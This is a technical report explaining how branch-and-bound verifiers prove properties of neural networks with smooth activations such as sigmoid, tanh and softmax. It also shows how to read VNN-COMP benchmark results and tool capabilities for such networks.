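# Verifying neural networks with smooth activations: the benchmarks and how branch-and-bound tools performed

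## What it takes to prove a property of a smooth network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some region, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs. The trained network is a fixed function in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of known weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result. The programs that attempt such proofs, called verifiers, were mostly developed around one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and returns a positive input unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into flat-sided regions and the whole network is one linear formula within each region.

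Many networks are not piecewise linear. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves, GELU is a rounded version of ReLU, and some networks use sine. LSTMs (recurrent networks for sequences) and transformers also multiply computed values together, and transformers use division and exponentials. This report calls any network operation that is not piecewise linear "smooth". *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) leaves sigmoid and tanh networks out of its search framework because its methods exploit piecewise linearity. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes splitting a neuron into cases as typical for piecewise-linear activations, though researchers have also made it work for general ones.

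### The problem

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) write the problem in a standard form in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, the paper that introduced GenBaB, a method for splitting smooth operations. Given a network f, a region C of allowed inputs, and a function s that turns the network's output into a single score, they define h(x) = s(f(x)). The task is to prove that h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

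The most common example is the robustness of an image classifier. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image that it labels correctly, and let C contain every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Define h(x) as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If h is positive throughout C, the classifier labels every image in C correctly. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, Shi and colleagues mostly use ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step on the usual 256-level scale. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and each value can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step. C therefore contains 3 to the power 3,072 images made of whole steps, as well as all the images in between.

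Running the network on many inputs does little to establish whether a property holds. An adversarial attack searches for an input that breaks the property, and finding one proves the property false. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that a failed attack proves nothing.

Other properties can be written in the same form. Brix and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance controller that must never rank a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bunel and colleagues show how to fold "and" and "or" conditions into h by adding minimum and maximum operations at the end of the network, so a verifier only has to establish the sign of the smallest value of h over C. When that value is positive, it is also the margin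 by which the property holds, and the size of the margin matters a great deal when the network contains smooth operations.

### Linear relaxation and linear bound propagation

Finding the minimum of h exactly is hard, so verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. To compute it, the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on the value z that enters each neuron's activation function. These two bounds form the neuron's pre-activation interval. The verifier replaces the activation curve over that interval with two straight lines, one below it and one above, which together are called the linear relaxation.

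Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, derived the upper and lower bounding lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan in a method called CROWN. To the right of zero these curves bend downwards, so the chord joining the two ends of the interval lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. To the left of zero, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. When the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left end and is tangent to the curve at a point to the right of zero, found by binary search. The lower line is built the same way from the right end. If the tangent point would fall outside the interval, CROWN uses the chord instead.

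The linear bounds on an operation with two inputs are planes. For a product xy with x ≥ p and y ≥ q, the quantity (x − p)(y − q) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives xy ≥ qx + py − pq. The right-hand side is a plane that never rises above the product. The other pairings of a bound on x with a bound on y give three more planes in the same way, one below the product and two above.

Linear bound propagation carries these lines backwards from the output to the input. Suppose the verifier has already established h(x) ≥ A·v + k, where v holds the outputs of some layer, A is a row of coefficients and k is a constant. Suppose too that the relaxation of that layer reads a·z + b ≤ v ≤ c·z + d, where z is the layer's input. Write A⁺ for the positive entries of A and A⁻ for the negative ones. A positive coefficient calls for the lower line and a negative coefficient for the upper line, so

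h(x) ≥ (A⁺a + A⁻c)·z + (A⁺b + A⁻d) + k.

The result has the same form as before but is one layer closer to the input. Substituting a layer that is already linear loses no accuracy. Repeating the substitution ends with h(x) ≥ A₀·x + k₀, where x is the input. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the allowed images is A₀·x₀ + k₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A₀.

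A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how bounding neurons with lines can give a tighter output bound than using their ranges alone. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, range over [−2, 2]. One hidden ReLU receives z = x₁ + x₂, the other receives −z, and the output y is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs. The property to prove is y > −5. Both pre-activation intervals are [−4, 4]. Taken separately, each ReLU can output up to 4, which gives only y ≥ −8 and is too weak to prove the property. The upper line for a ReLU with input z on [−4, 4] is z/2 + 2, and for input −z it is −z/2 + 2. Substituting these lines gives y ≥ −(z/2 + 2) − (−z/2 + 2) = −4, which proves the property. The z terms cancel because both lines are written in terms of the same z.

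The pre-activation intervals come from the same procedure, applied to each hidden neuron as if it were the output. They tend to widen from layer to layer because the looseness of each relaxation carries over into the next. The procedure is still fast. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and tanh, sigmoid and arctan took only about 20% longer than ReLU. Smooth operations therefore add little time to a single pass, but they become slow to handle when the bound from that pass fails to reach zero and the verifier has to refine it.

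### Branch-and-bound

The refinement is branch-and-bound (BaB). In Bunel and colleagues' version, the verifier starts with a list containing only the original problem. It takes a problem off the list, splits it into parts that together cover it, and computes a lower bound for each part. It discards the parts whose bound is above zero and puts the others back on the list. When the list is empty, the property holds. If the verifier finds an input with h(x) ≤ 0, the property is false and the search stops.

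One way to split the problem is to halve the range of one input value. Bunel and colleagues note that this is simple and tightens the intervals at every layer, since every layer depends on the input. It suits networks with few inputs but works badly on images. Halving each value of a 3,072-value image just once would make 2 to the power 3,072 boxes, and there is no quick way to tell which few values are worth halving.

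The alternative is neuron splitting, which cuts the interval of a neuron's pre-activation value z. For a ReLU, the cut is at zero, so one part assumes z ≥ 0 and the other z < 0. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls this far more efficient than input splitting when there are many inputs. However, each cut adds a condition on a hidden value, and the lower bound has to take that condition into account. In an example from *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a neuron has input x + y and a split elsewhere has imposed x − y ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use that condition. It also fails to detect many subproblems whose conditions contradict each other, so the verifier can keep splitting them needlessly. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding the conditions to the backward pass with adjustable multipliers, and the pass can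 still run on a graphics processor (GPU).

### Why ReLU is the easy case

The area between a relaxation's two lines is a good measure of how loose the relaxation is, and GenBaB minimises this area when it chooses where to cut an interval. For a ReLU with pre-activation interval [−2, 2], the upper line is z/2 + 1 and the parallel lower line is z/2, so the area between them is 4. Cutting the interval at zero leaves a ReLU that is the constant 0 on the left and z on the right. The area is then zero because both lines coincide with the function in each part.

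For tanh over the same interval, the best pair of parallel lines encloses an area of about 1.59, well under half the ReLU figure, so tanh is easier to enclose before any split. Splitting the interval at zero only reduces the area to 1.13, because each half of the function still curves.

| Cuts on [−2, 2] | Pieces | Area for ReLU | Area for tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 | 1.59 |
| at 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.13 |
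| at −1, 0 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| every 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |

After that, each halving of the pieces cuts the area to about a quarter. The area never reaches zero because no part of tanh is straight.

How much of this error a proof can tolerate depends on the margin. With tanh in place of ReLU and inputs narrowed to [−1, 1], the toy network keeps z within [−2, 2]. Its two neurons cancel because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so h, the output plus a constant m, equals m everywhere. Bound propagation misses the cancellation because it encloses each neuron separately. Its lower bound on h is m − 0.40 without cuts, m − 0.28 with both neurons cut at zero, m − 0.08 with further cuts at −1 and 1, and m − 0.02 with pieces of width 0.5. A margin of 0.3 therefore requires one cut per neuron, while a margin of 0.001 requires about forty equal pieces. These counts are for two neurons fed by a single value. In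 a network with hundreds of neurons, the number of pieces for one neuron multiplies with the number for the next.

Branch and bound must eventually finish on a ReLU network, but it may never finish on a smooth one. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, there are at most 2 to the power N ways to assign N ReLUs to their zero or linear sides. Once every ReLU has a side, the network is linear and the subproblem is easy to decide. The number of cases may be hopelessly large, but it is finite. A smooth network has no finite list of cases, because every piece can be cut again. If the minimum of h is comfortably positive, fine enough pieces will prove the property, and if it is clearly below zero, the search will eventually find an input that violates the property. A minimum close to zero is harder, because the error in the bounds must shrink below a tiny margin. If the minimum is exactly zero,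 the lower bound may approach zero forever while every input tried still gives a positive h. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method but has the same limit. It encloses each smooth activation between two step functions, and can guarantee an answer only for strict margins, as the steps become arbitrarily narrow.

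### Soundness, completeness and the possible results

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition that also rules out false counterexamples. False proofs are the greater concern because they are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network on the reported input. Linear relaxation is sound by construction, as long as the lines enclose the function and the program computes them correctly.

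A verifier is complete if it always finishes with a definite answer, given enough time. Branch-and-bound can be complete on ReLU networks, but Isac and colleagues knew of no complete algorithm for smooth networks. They proved that an algorithm that could settle every property of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation exists if and only if there is also an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the latter algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) still described decidability for functions such as tanh as depending on contested hypotheses.

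Allowing a small tolerance instead of demanding an exact answer removes the obstacle. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within a distance δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. For tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activations, this problem is NP-complete even when no layer has more than six neurons. Exact ReLU verification is also NP-complete. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) builds a tolerance into an algorithm. The search stops as soon as it finds an input where h is at most δ, so under mild assumptions it always ends with either a proof or a near-counterexample. The near-counterexample is occasionally a false alarm, but the tolerance doesn't weaken the proofs.

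In practice, a time limit usually ends the search long before any of this theory applies, for both ReLU and smooth networks. The unit of comparison is the instance, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines as one network, one property and one time limit. An instance is verified if the tool proves the property and falsified if it finds a counterexample. It is unsolved if the tool runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown", in which case the property may or may not hold.

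Most of the public evidence on how verifiers perform comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, in which the organisers test entrants' tools on shared instances. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It is a GPU verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and uses GenBaB to split smooth operations.

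## Finding the relevant benchmarks and reading their scores

VNN-COMP groups its instances into benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. The 2026 competition had 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, most of which contain only ReLU networks. A tool's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles sigmoid or sine. To judge that, readers have to find the few benchmarks that contain smooth operations and read their results separately.

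### Benchmarks with smooth operations

Softmax, which appears in the table below, is the step in a transformer that turns a list of numbers into positive weights. It takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

| Benchmark | Smooth operations | Parameters | Inputs | Years | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early MNIST sets | sigmoid, tanh | fully connected networks, sizes vary | 784 | 2020–2021 | before tracks |
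| NN4Sys | sigmoid | 33,000 to 37 million | 1–308 | 2021–2026 | regular |
| dist-shift | sigmoid | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 2023–2026 | regular |
| cGAN | softmax and multiplication, in the transformer versions | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 2023–2026 | regular |
| ml4acopf | sigmoid, sine, cosine, square | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22–402 | 2023–2026 | extended until 2025, regular in 2026 |
| ViT | softmax, multiplication | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 2023–2026 | extended until 2025, regular in 2026 |
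| YOLO | sigmoid | no reliable figure | 8,112 | 2023–2026 | extended until 2025, regular in 2026 |
| LSNC | sine, cosine, square | 210 and 406 | 8 | 2024 | extended |
| Collins Aerospace | square | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 2024–2026 | extended |

The early sets contain classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The NN4Sys networks come from computer systems and predict where a record sits in a database, how many rows a query will return, or what quality of video to stream. In dist-shift, one network shears a handwritten digit and a second classifies the result. cGAN joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated image. The ml4acopf networks predict settings for a power grid, ViT contains small vision transformers, YOLO is an object detector, and LSNC concerns the stability of a drone's controller.

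Most of these benchmarks date from 2023. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), the α,β-CROWN team reports that it had just extended branch-and-bound from ReLU to general nonlinear operations, with ml4acopf as its example. Results from before 2023 mainly show how well verifiers handled smooth operations without branching on them.

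A network's input count can exceed the number of inputs that vary within an instance. A dist-shift network takes 792 values, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed digit. Only the other eight, which control the shearing, vary. Input splitting is therefore a realistic option for dist-shift, unlike for ViT, where all 3,072 values vary.

Some instances in the listed benchmarks involve no smooth operation. cGAN, for example, mixes convolutional networks with transformers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that nnenum, a tool built for ReLU networks, proved seven of the nine cGAN properties that other tools proved. A good cGAN score is therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle attention, the part of a transformer that uses softmax and multiplication.

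The overview tables in the competition reports also contain mistakes. For YOLO they list 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, although the benchmark has a single network and its input is an image of 3 × 52 × 52 values. The row looks copied from NN4Sys. The same tables list a vision transformer under LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft. LinearizeNN almost certainly has no smooth operations, because in 2026 a tool called Bright solved all 60 of its instances, and Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The table above therefore leaves LinearizeNN out. The safest check is to open the network file, which is in the public ONNX format and lists every operation.

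Benchmark names can also mislead. LSNC-ReLU, which ran in 2025 and 2026, replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network and has no smooth operations. The version with sine and cosine appears in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Two benchmarks that were new in 2026, adaptive-cruise-control-non-linear and smart-turn-multimodal, may also belong in the table, but Ladner and colleagues do not describe either. Adaptive-cruise-control-non-linear comes only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for writing properties. That version allows nonlinear operations in the property, so "non-linear" may refer to the property and not the network.

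### How the rules turn answers into scores

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. ViT, for example, has 200 instances with 100 seconds each, while YOLO has 72 that average five minutes. The organisers do not always enforce the cap. In 2026, the limits for ml4acopf's 69 instances averaged ten minutes and totalled 11.5 hours. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks and adjust the limits accordingly.

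Teams choose among three types of Amazon cloud machine that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer processors. A team can switch machines from one year to the next. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, ran without a GPU in 2025 and proved 40 of the 194 NN4Sys properties. In 2026 it ran on a GPU machine and proved 163. Its developers had also changed the software, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hardware.

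Teams also choose their tools' settings, and some choose them separately for each benchmark. Vanderbilt University's NNV team describes doing this, while George Mason University's NeuralSAT team says its verifier needs no such tuning. A tuned tool's competition result is closer to what an expert user could get than to what the default settings would give.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether the tool proved the property or found a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a timeout, an error or an "unknown" answer earns nothing. There has been no bonus for speed since 2023. With c correct and w wrong answers, a tool's points on a benchmark are

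points = 10c − 150w.

One wrong answer thus cancels the points from fifteen correct ones. This deters guessing only if somebody catches the wrong guesses, and the organisers usually do not know the true answer. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second tool must supply a counterexample that the organisers can confirm by running the network on it. If nobody finds one, the claimed proof counts as correct. A tool that answered "verified" every time would therefore end with a positive score as long as other tools refuted fewer than one in 16 of its answers.

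The organisers then divide each tool's points by those of the best tool on the same benchmark:

score = 100 × points / best tool's points.

A negative total counts as zero. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and a tool's overall score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, so every benchmark carries the same weight regardless of its size. In 2025, when the best tools solved everything in both benchmarks, one cGAN instance was worth 4.8 points of the overall score and one NN4Sys instance was worth 0.5.

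Since 2024, the competition has had a regular track and an extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one participant but fewer than half do. The organisers score both tracks but use the regular track for the final ranking of tools.

In 2025, ml4acopf, ViT and YOLO were all in the extended track. Only three of the 16 regular benchmarks (NN4Sys, dist-shift and cGAN) had smooth operations, so a tool could place well with little support for such operations. In 2026, six of the 24 regular benchmarks had them. The instance counts and results in the 2026 report show ml4acopf, ViT and YOLO in the regular track, but one overview table still labels them as extended, apparently a leftover from 2025.

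### A worked example: YOLO in 2025

The YOLO network is a version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. It divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five bounding boxes for each, 845 in all. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

Four tools have results on the benchmark's 72 instances. None found a counterexample, so every solved instance is a claimed proof. The last column below shows the scores recalculated as if NNV had not taken part.

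| Tool | Solved | Share solved | Points | Score | Score without NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 98.6% | 710 | 100.0 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 84.7% | 610 | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 72.2% | 520 | 73.2 | 85.2 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 55.6% | 400 | 56.3 | 65.6 |

α,β-CROWN solved 61 of 72 instances, which is 84.7%. Its score is 610 / 710, or 85.9, because the comparison is with NNV's 71 solved instances and not with all 72. The two figures are close here only because NNV solved nearly everything. Without NNV, the same 61 answers would have scored 100.

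The penalty could also have changed the ranking. If another tool had refuted one of NNV's 71 answers, NNV would have had 70 × 10 − 150 = 550 points, and α,β-CROWN would have led with a score of 100 to NNV's 90.2. NNV's 2025 entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its 71 answers may not all be proofs.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 66 of 72 YOLO instances, five more than before, and its score rose 14 points to 100. Most of the score increase came from NNV's absence from that year's YOLO results.

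### A score of 100 can hide many unsolved instances

A score of 100 means only that no other tool earned more points. On ViT in 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 100 but left 75 of the 200 instances unsolved. It also scored 100 on dist-shift, where it solved all 72 instances. The "Solved" column in the results tables is the one to use for judging whether a tool is likely to solve an instance.

Even the solved share is not strictly comparable between years, because the instances can change. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 dist-shift instances in both 2025 and 2026. It proved 65 properties and falsified seven in 2025, but proved 64 and falsified eight in 2026, so the two sets of instances must have differed.

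A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like, so "sat" (satisfiable) means one exists and the property is false, while "unsat" means the property is proved. The "Verified" column in each benchmark's table counts only proofs, but the "instances verified" in the summary for the whole competition also include counterexamples. For example, α,β-CROWN's 3,164 verified instances for 2026 are made up of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

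### Designers remove instances before the competition

Benchmark designers often choose instances that are hard to verify or falsify. For ViT, they started from CIFAR-10 test images and ran a strong attack with 1,000 restarts on each. They discarded the images on which the attack succeeded and those that a basic CROWN-style bound could verify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of the two networks.

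The share of instances a tool solves on such a benchmark is far below the share of ordinary images it could handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, the attack breaks 300 of them and the basic bound proves 500. The benchmark draws on the remaining 200. A tool that proves half of these has a solved share of 50%, but with the 500 easy images included, it can prove 600 of the 700 that the attack did not break, or 86%.

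Removing the instances that CROWN can prove can also make a method look useless, even though CROWN is often enough for an ordinary problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, runs an attack and then tries CROWN and an optimised version of it, with no branch-and-bound. It proved none of the properties in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two ReLU image benchmarks whose designers had removed the instances that CROWN could prove. It is also missing from the ViT results, although it entered every benchmark. On dist-shift, whose description mentions no such filter, it proved 53 of the 64 true properties.

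The size of the effect is clearest in another ReLU benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 5% timed out. The designer then chose a fixed number of instances from each range of running times, so the properties that timed out make up 30% of the benchmark.

Designers may also adjust the properties. The proposers of ml4acopf varied the size of the input changes and the permitted violations until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples, though tools in the competition still found a few. Brix and colleagues describe how the designers of LSNC shrank the input regions until the problems were suitably difficult for the time limit. A result on LSNC therefore applies to pieces of the original region and does not show that the controller is stable throughout it.

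The α,β-CROWN team proposed NN4Sys, ViT, LSNC and YOLO, and for ViT the basic bound used to filter out easy instances was an early form of its own method. The remaining instances are therefore hard relative to one family of methods, and some may be easy for a tool that encloses the operations differently. There is no sign that the selection favours α,β-CROWN.

Removing false properties also makes it harder to catch unsound verifiers, which claim to prove properties that are false. ViT's designers warn that their benchmark may not reveal such verifiers for this reason, but in CIFAR-100 they kept counterexamples in about 18% of the instances to catch these errors.

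### What an unsolved instance can mean

The benchmark tables do not distinguish timeouts, errors and "unknown" answers, but the differences matter when choosing a tool. More time or a faster GPU may resolve a timeout, whereas fixing an error caused by an unsupported operation requires new code. An "unknown" may result from the tool's design. SuperSimple has no way to refine its bounds, so it returns "unknown" whenever they are too loose.

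Tools probably failed on many NN4Sys instances because they did not support the networks. For example, nnenum solved 22 of the 194 instances in both 2025 and 2026. It is built for ReLU networks and the benchmark includes sigmoid, so it likely could not process some of the other networks. The table does not distinguish those instances from ones where a tool ran out of time with a proof nearly finished.

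An instance may also be unsolved because the property is false and no attack has found a counterexample. When every tool fails on an instance, readers can't tell from the results whether the property holds. For ViT, the attack upper bound is at most 200 because the designers removed the instances their attack could break, but fewer properties may actually hold.

A tool can also be missing from a benchmark's results. In 2026, the organisers left out any tool that timed out on every instance, so a missing row can mean either that the team never entered or that its tool solved nothing. The benchmark lists in the teams' own descriptions do not always show which explanation is right, because they can be incomplete. In 2025, the NNV team did not list YOLO, the benchmark on which NNV came first.

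The instance-level tables at the end of the competition reports resolve part of this. Each row gives the result for one instance and every tool's running time. A dash marks an instance that the tool did not solve, and a red cross marks a penalty. In one 2026 row for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, PyRAT found a counterexample after 5.8 seconds, NeuralSAT has a dash and nnenum has a cross. The dash does not show whether NeuralSAT used up its 116 seconds or stopped early.

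These tables are also the only ones that show whether two tools solved the same instances. The 40 YOLO instances that PyRAT proved could all be among the 61 that α,β-CROWN proved, or they could include some of the 11 that α,β-CROWN missed. Running both tools would prove more instances than running α,β-CROWN alone only in the second case.

Readers looking for the reason behind a dash can start with the tool's result file, which the organisers publish as a CSV file together with their scoring scripts. A run whose time reached the limit probably timed out, while one that ended within seconds more likely hit an error or an unsupported operation.

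If the file is unclear, readers can run the instance again, because the networks, properties and most of the tools are public. In 2026 the organisers also released their evaluation platform, which reproduces the competition's procedure on a private server. Running the tool with ten times the time limit and reading its error messages will usually show whether it was too slow or could not process the network.

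## Choosing a verifier that accepts smooth operations

A verifier may load a smooth network without an error and still prove almost nothing about it. If the tool has a relaxation for every operation in the file, it can compute an initial bound, but many tools can tighten that bound only by splitting ReLU neurons. On a network that mixes ReLU with sigmoid, such a tool can fix every ReLU as active or inactive and still have a loose bound, because the remaining error comes from sigmoids that it cannot split.

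A tool that cannot split a tanh neuron can still tighten its bounds by splitting the input ranges, if few inputs vary. In the toy network with two tanh neurons, both inputs range over [−1, 1] and the lower bound without splitting is m − 0.40. Halving both input ranges makes four boxes. The value z = x₁ + x₂ ranges over [−2, 0] in one box, over [0, 2] in another and over [−1, 1] in the other two. The weakest of the four bounds is m − 0.28, the same as after splitting both neurons at zero. Input splitting does not help on an image benchmark such as ViT, where too many inputs vary.

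### What current tools accept and split

Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its own tool for VNN-COMP 2026. Most teams do not list the activation functions their tool accepts, and several do not say which neurons it splits. The results partly show which functions a tool accepts, so the third column below lists the benchmarks on which each tool reported at least one proof, out of these four: dist-shift and YOLO (sigmoid), ViT (softmax and multiplication) and ml4acopf (sigmoid, sine, cosine and square). Gurobi is a commercial optimisation solver.

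| Tool | Smooth operations its team lists | Proofs reported in 2026 | What it splits | Hardware | Outside licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions; also recurrent networks and transformers | all four | inputs, ReLU neurons, smooth neurons | CPU or GPU | Gurobi for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | no list | all four | not stated | GPU | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | sigmoid, softmax, others | all four | inputs or ReLU neurons | CPU or GPU | closed source, free for academic research |
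| NeuralSAT | no list | all four | neurons, kind not stated | GPU | Gurobi |
| n2v | no list | dist-shift, ml4acopf, ViT | not stated | CPU and GPU | none |
| SuperSimple | no list | dist-shift, ml4acopf, YOLO | nothing | CPU or GPU | none |
| NNV | no list | dist-shift, ml4acopf | not stated | CPU, with one GPU mode | MATLAB |
| CORA | no list | dist-shift | inputs and neurons, kind not stated | GPU | MATLAB |
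| ACT | no list | dist-shift, ViT (doubtful) | not stated | CPU and GPU | Gurobi optional |
| Agate | "most common ONNX operators" | none | inputs | CPU and GPU | none |
| nnenum | none, ReLU only | none | ReLU neurons | CPU | Gurobi optional |

The table omits Bright, which supports only ReLU networks, and SobolBox, which relies on sampling and so cannot prove a property. A proof on ml4acopf is weaker evidence than one on the other three benchmarks, because ml4acopf has nine networks and the totals do not show which of them a tool could handle.

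α,β-CROWN is the only 2026 entrant whose team describes branching on smooth operations, which it does through GenBaB. It can also split inputs. In 2025 the team added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that it has already proved and tightens the intervals of hidden neurons. According to the team's entry in Kaulen and colleagues, this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller. The step works with both input and neuron splitting. The team publishes two versions of the code and recommends the competition version only for reproducing competition results.

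PyRAT is based on abstract interpretation, which passes a set of possible values through the network. It uses zonotopes, sets that represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the toy network, the inputs are two such unknowns, e₁ and e₂, so z = e₁ + e₂. Over [−2, 2], tanh(z) stays within about 0.2 of the line 0.58z, so the first neuron outputs 0.58e₁ + 0.58e₂ + 0.2e₃, where the new unknown e₃ stands for the error of the line. The second neuron receives −z and outputs −0.58e₁ − 0.58e₂ + 0.2e₄. Adding the two outputs cancels the e₁ and e₂ terms and leaves an error of at most 0.4, the same bound as linear bound propagation gave.

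Every smooth neuron adds an error term like e₃, which would shrink if the neuron's interval were split, but PyRAT's team does not describe doing this. The tool splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger ReLU networks. The team claims completeness only for ReLU networks. On a network with many inputs and few ReLUs, PyRAT may not be able to improve much on its first bound. The team guarantees protection against rounding errors only when PyRAT runs on a CPU.

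NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, use star sets, as does nnenum. A star set resembles a zonotope but need not be symmetric, so it can fit the true set of values more closely, but finding a bound requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. NNV starts with a loose approximation, moves to a tighter one if the proof fails, and finishes with an exact analysis where possible. Star sets have flat sides and cannot follow a tanh curve exactly, so on a smooth network the refinement has to stop at an approximation. A user who needs a proof should switch off NNV's probabilistic mode. n2v is a Python rewrite of NNV that needs no MATLAB licence.

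CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes. Besides splitting inputs and neurons, it repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still violate the property, which narrows the region left to search. This technique doesn't depend on ReLU, so it may help on smooth networks, but there is little evidence either way. Of the four smooth benchmarks in the table, the team entered only dist-shift, where eight inputs vary.

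NeuralSAT takes its search method from SAT solvers. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the tool records the choices responsible and never tries that combination again. This suits ReLU, where each neuron is either active or inactive. The team does not explain how the method treats a sigmoid, but NeuralSAT reported proofs on all four benchmarks, so it can at least bound their operations.

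Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second in 2026 with an overall score of 2,278.6, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. The team mentions optimised relaxations only for ReLU and does not say which neurons the solver splits. But Vibecheck proved more than half of the ViT instances, which were all chosen to be too hard for a basic CROWN-style bound, so it must have tighter relaxations than basic CROWN, some useful form of splitting, or both. Users can check the public code to find out. The competition's overview lists no outside licence for Vibecheck, but the team's own entry lists Gurobi, so it is safer to plan for needing a Gurobi licence.

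SuperSimple is a useful first test. It uses auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, and needs neither a GPU nor a licence. If SuperSimple proves a property, the user doesn't need to set up a larger tool. If it returns "unknown", the library accepts the network but the proof needs refinement.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, calls for more caution. It reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but on dist-shift it received seven penalties for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. Unless someone confirms the ViT proofs, they are a poor reason to choose ACT. Invalid counterexamples ruined the score of Agate, an early prototype. Its developer blames a late bug and has since fixed it. Even without the bug, Agate computes only simple interval bounds, which ignore the dependencies between neurons that linear bounds and zonotopes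 keep.

### Two earlier tools for sigmoid and tanh

VeriNet, which Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio introduced in 2020, could branch on smooth neurons three years before α,β-CROWN could. It bounds each neuron with linear formulas in the network's inputs and uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it estimates how strongly each neuron affects the output bounds, splits an influential one and repeats the process on each part. This works for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. VeriNet runs on a CPU and needs a commercial linear-programming solver.

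Marabou instead builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Haoze Wu and colleagues extended Marabou to sigmoid in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), the source of the dist-shift benchmark. Their method, counterexample-guided refinement, starts with a coarse relaxation and improves it only where it has produced a false counterexample.

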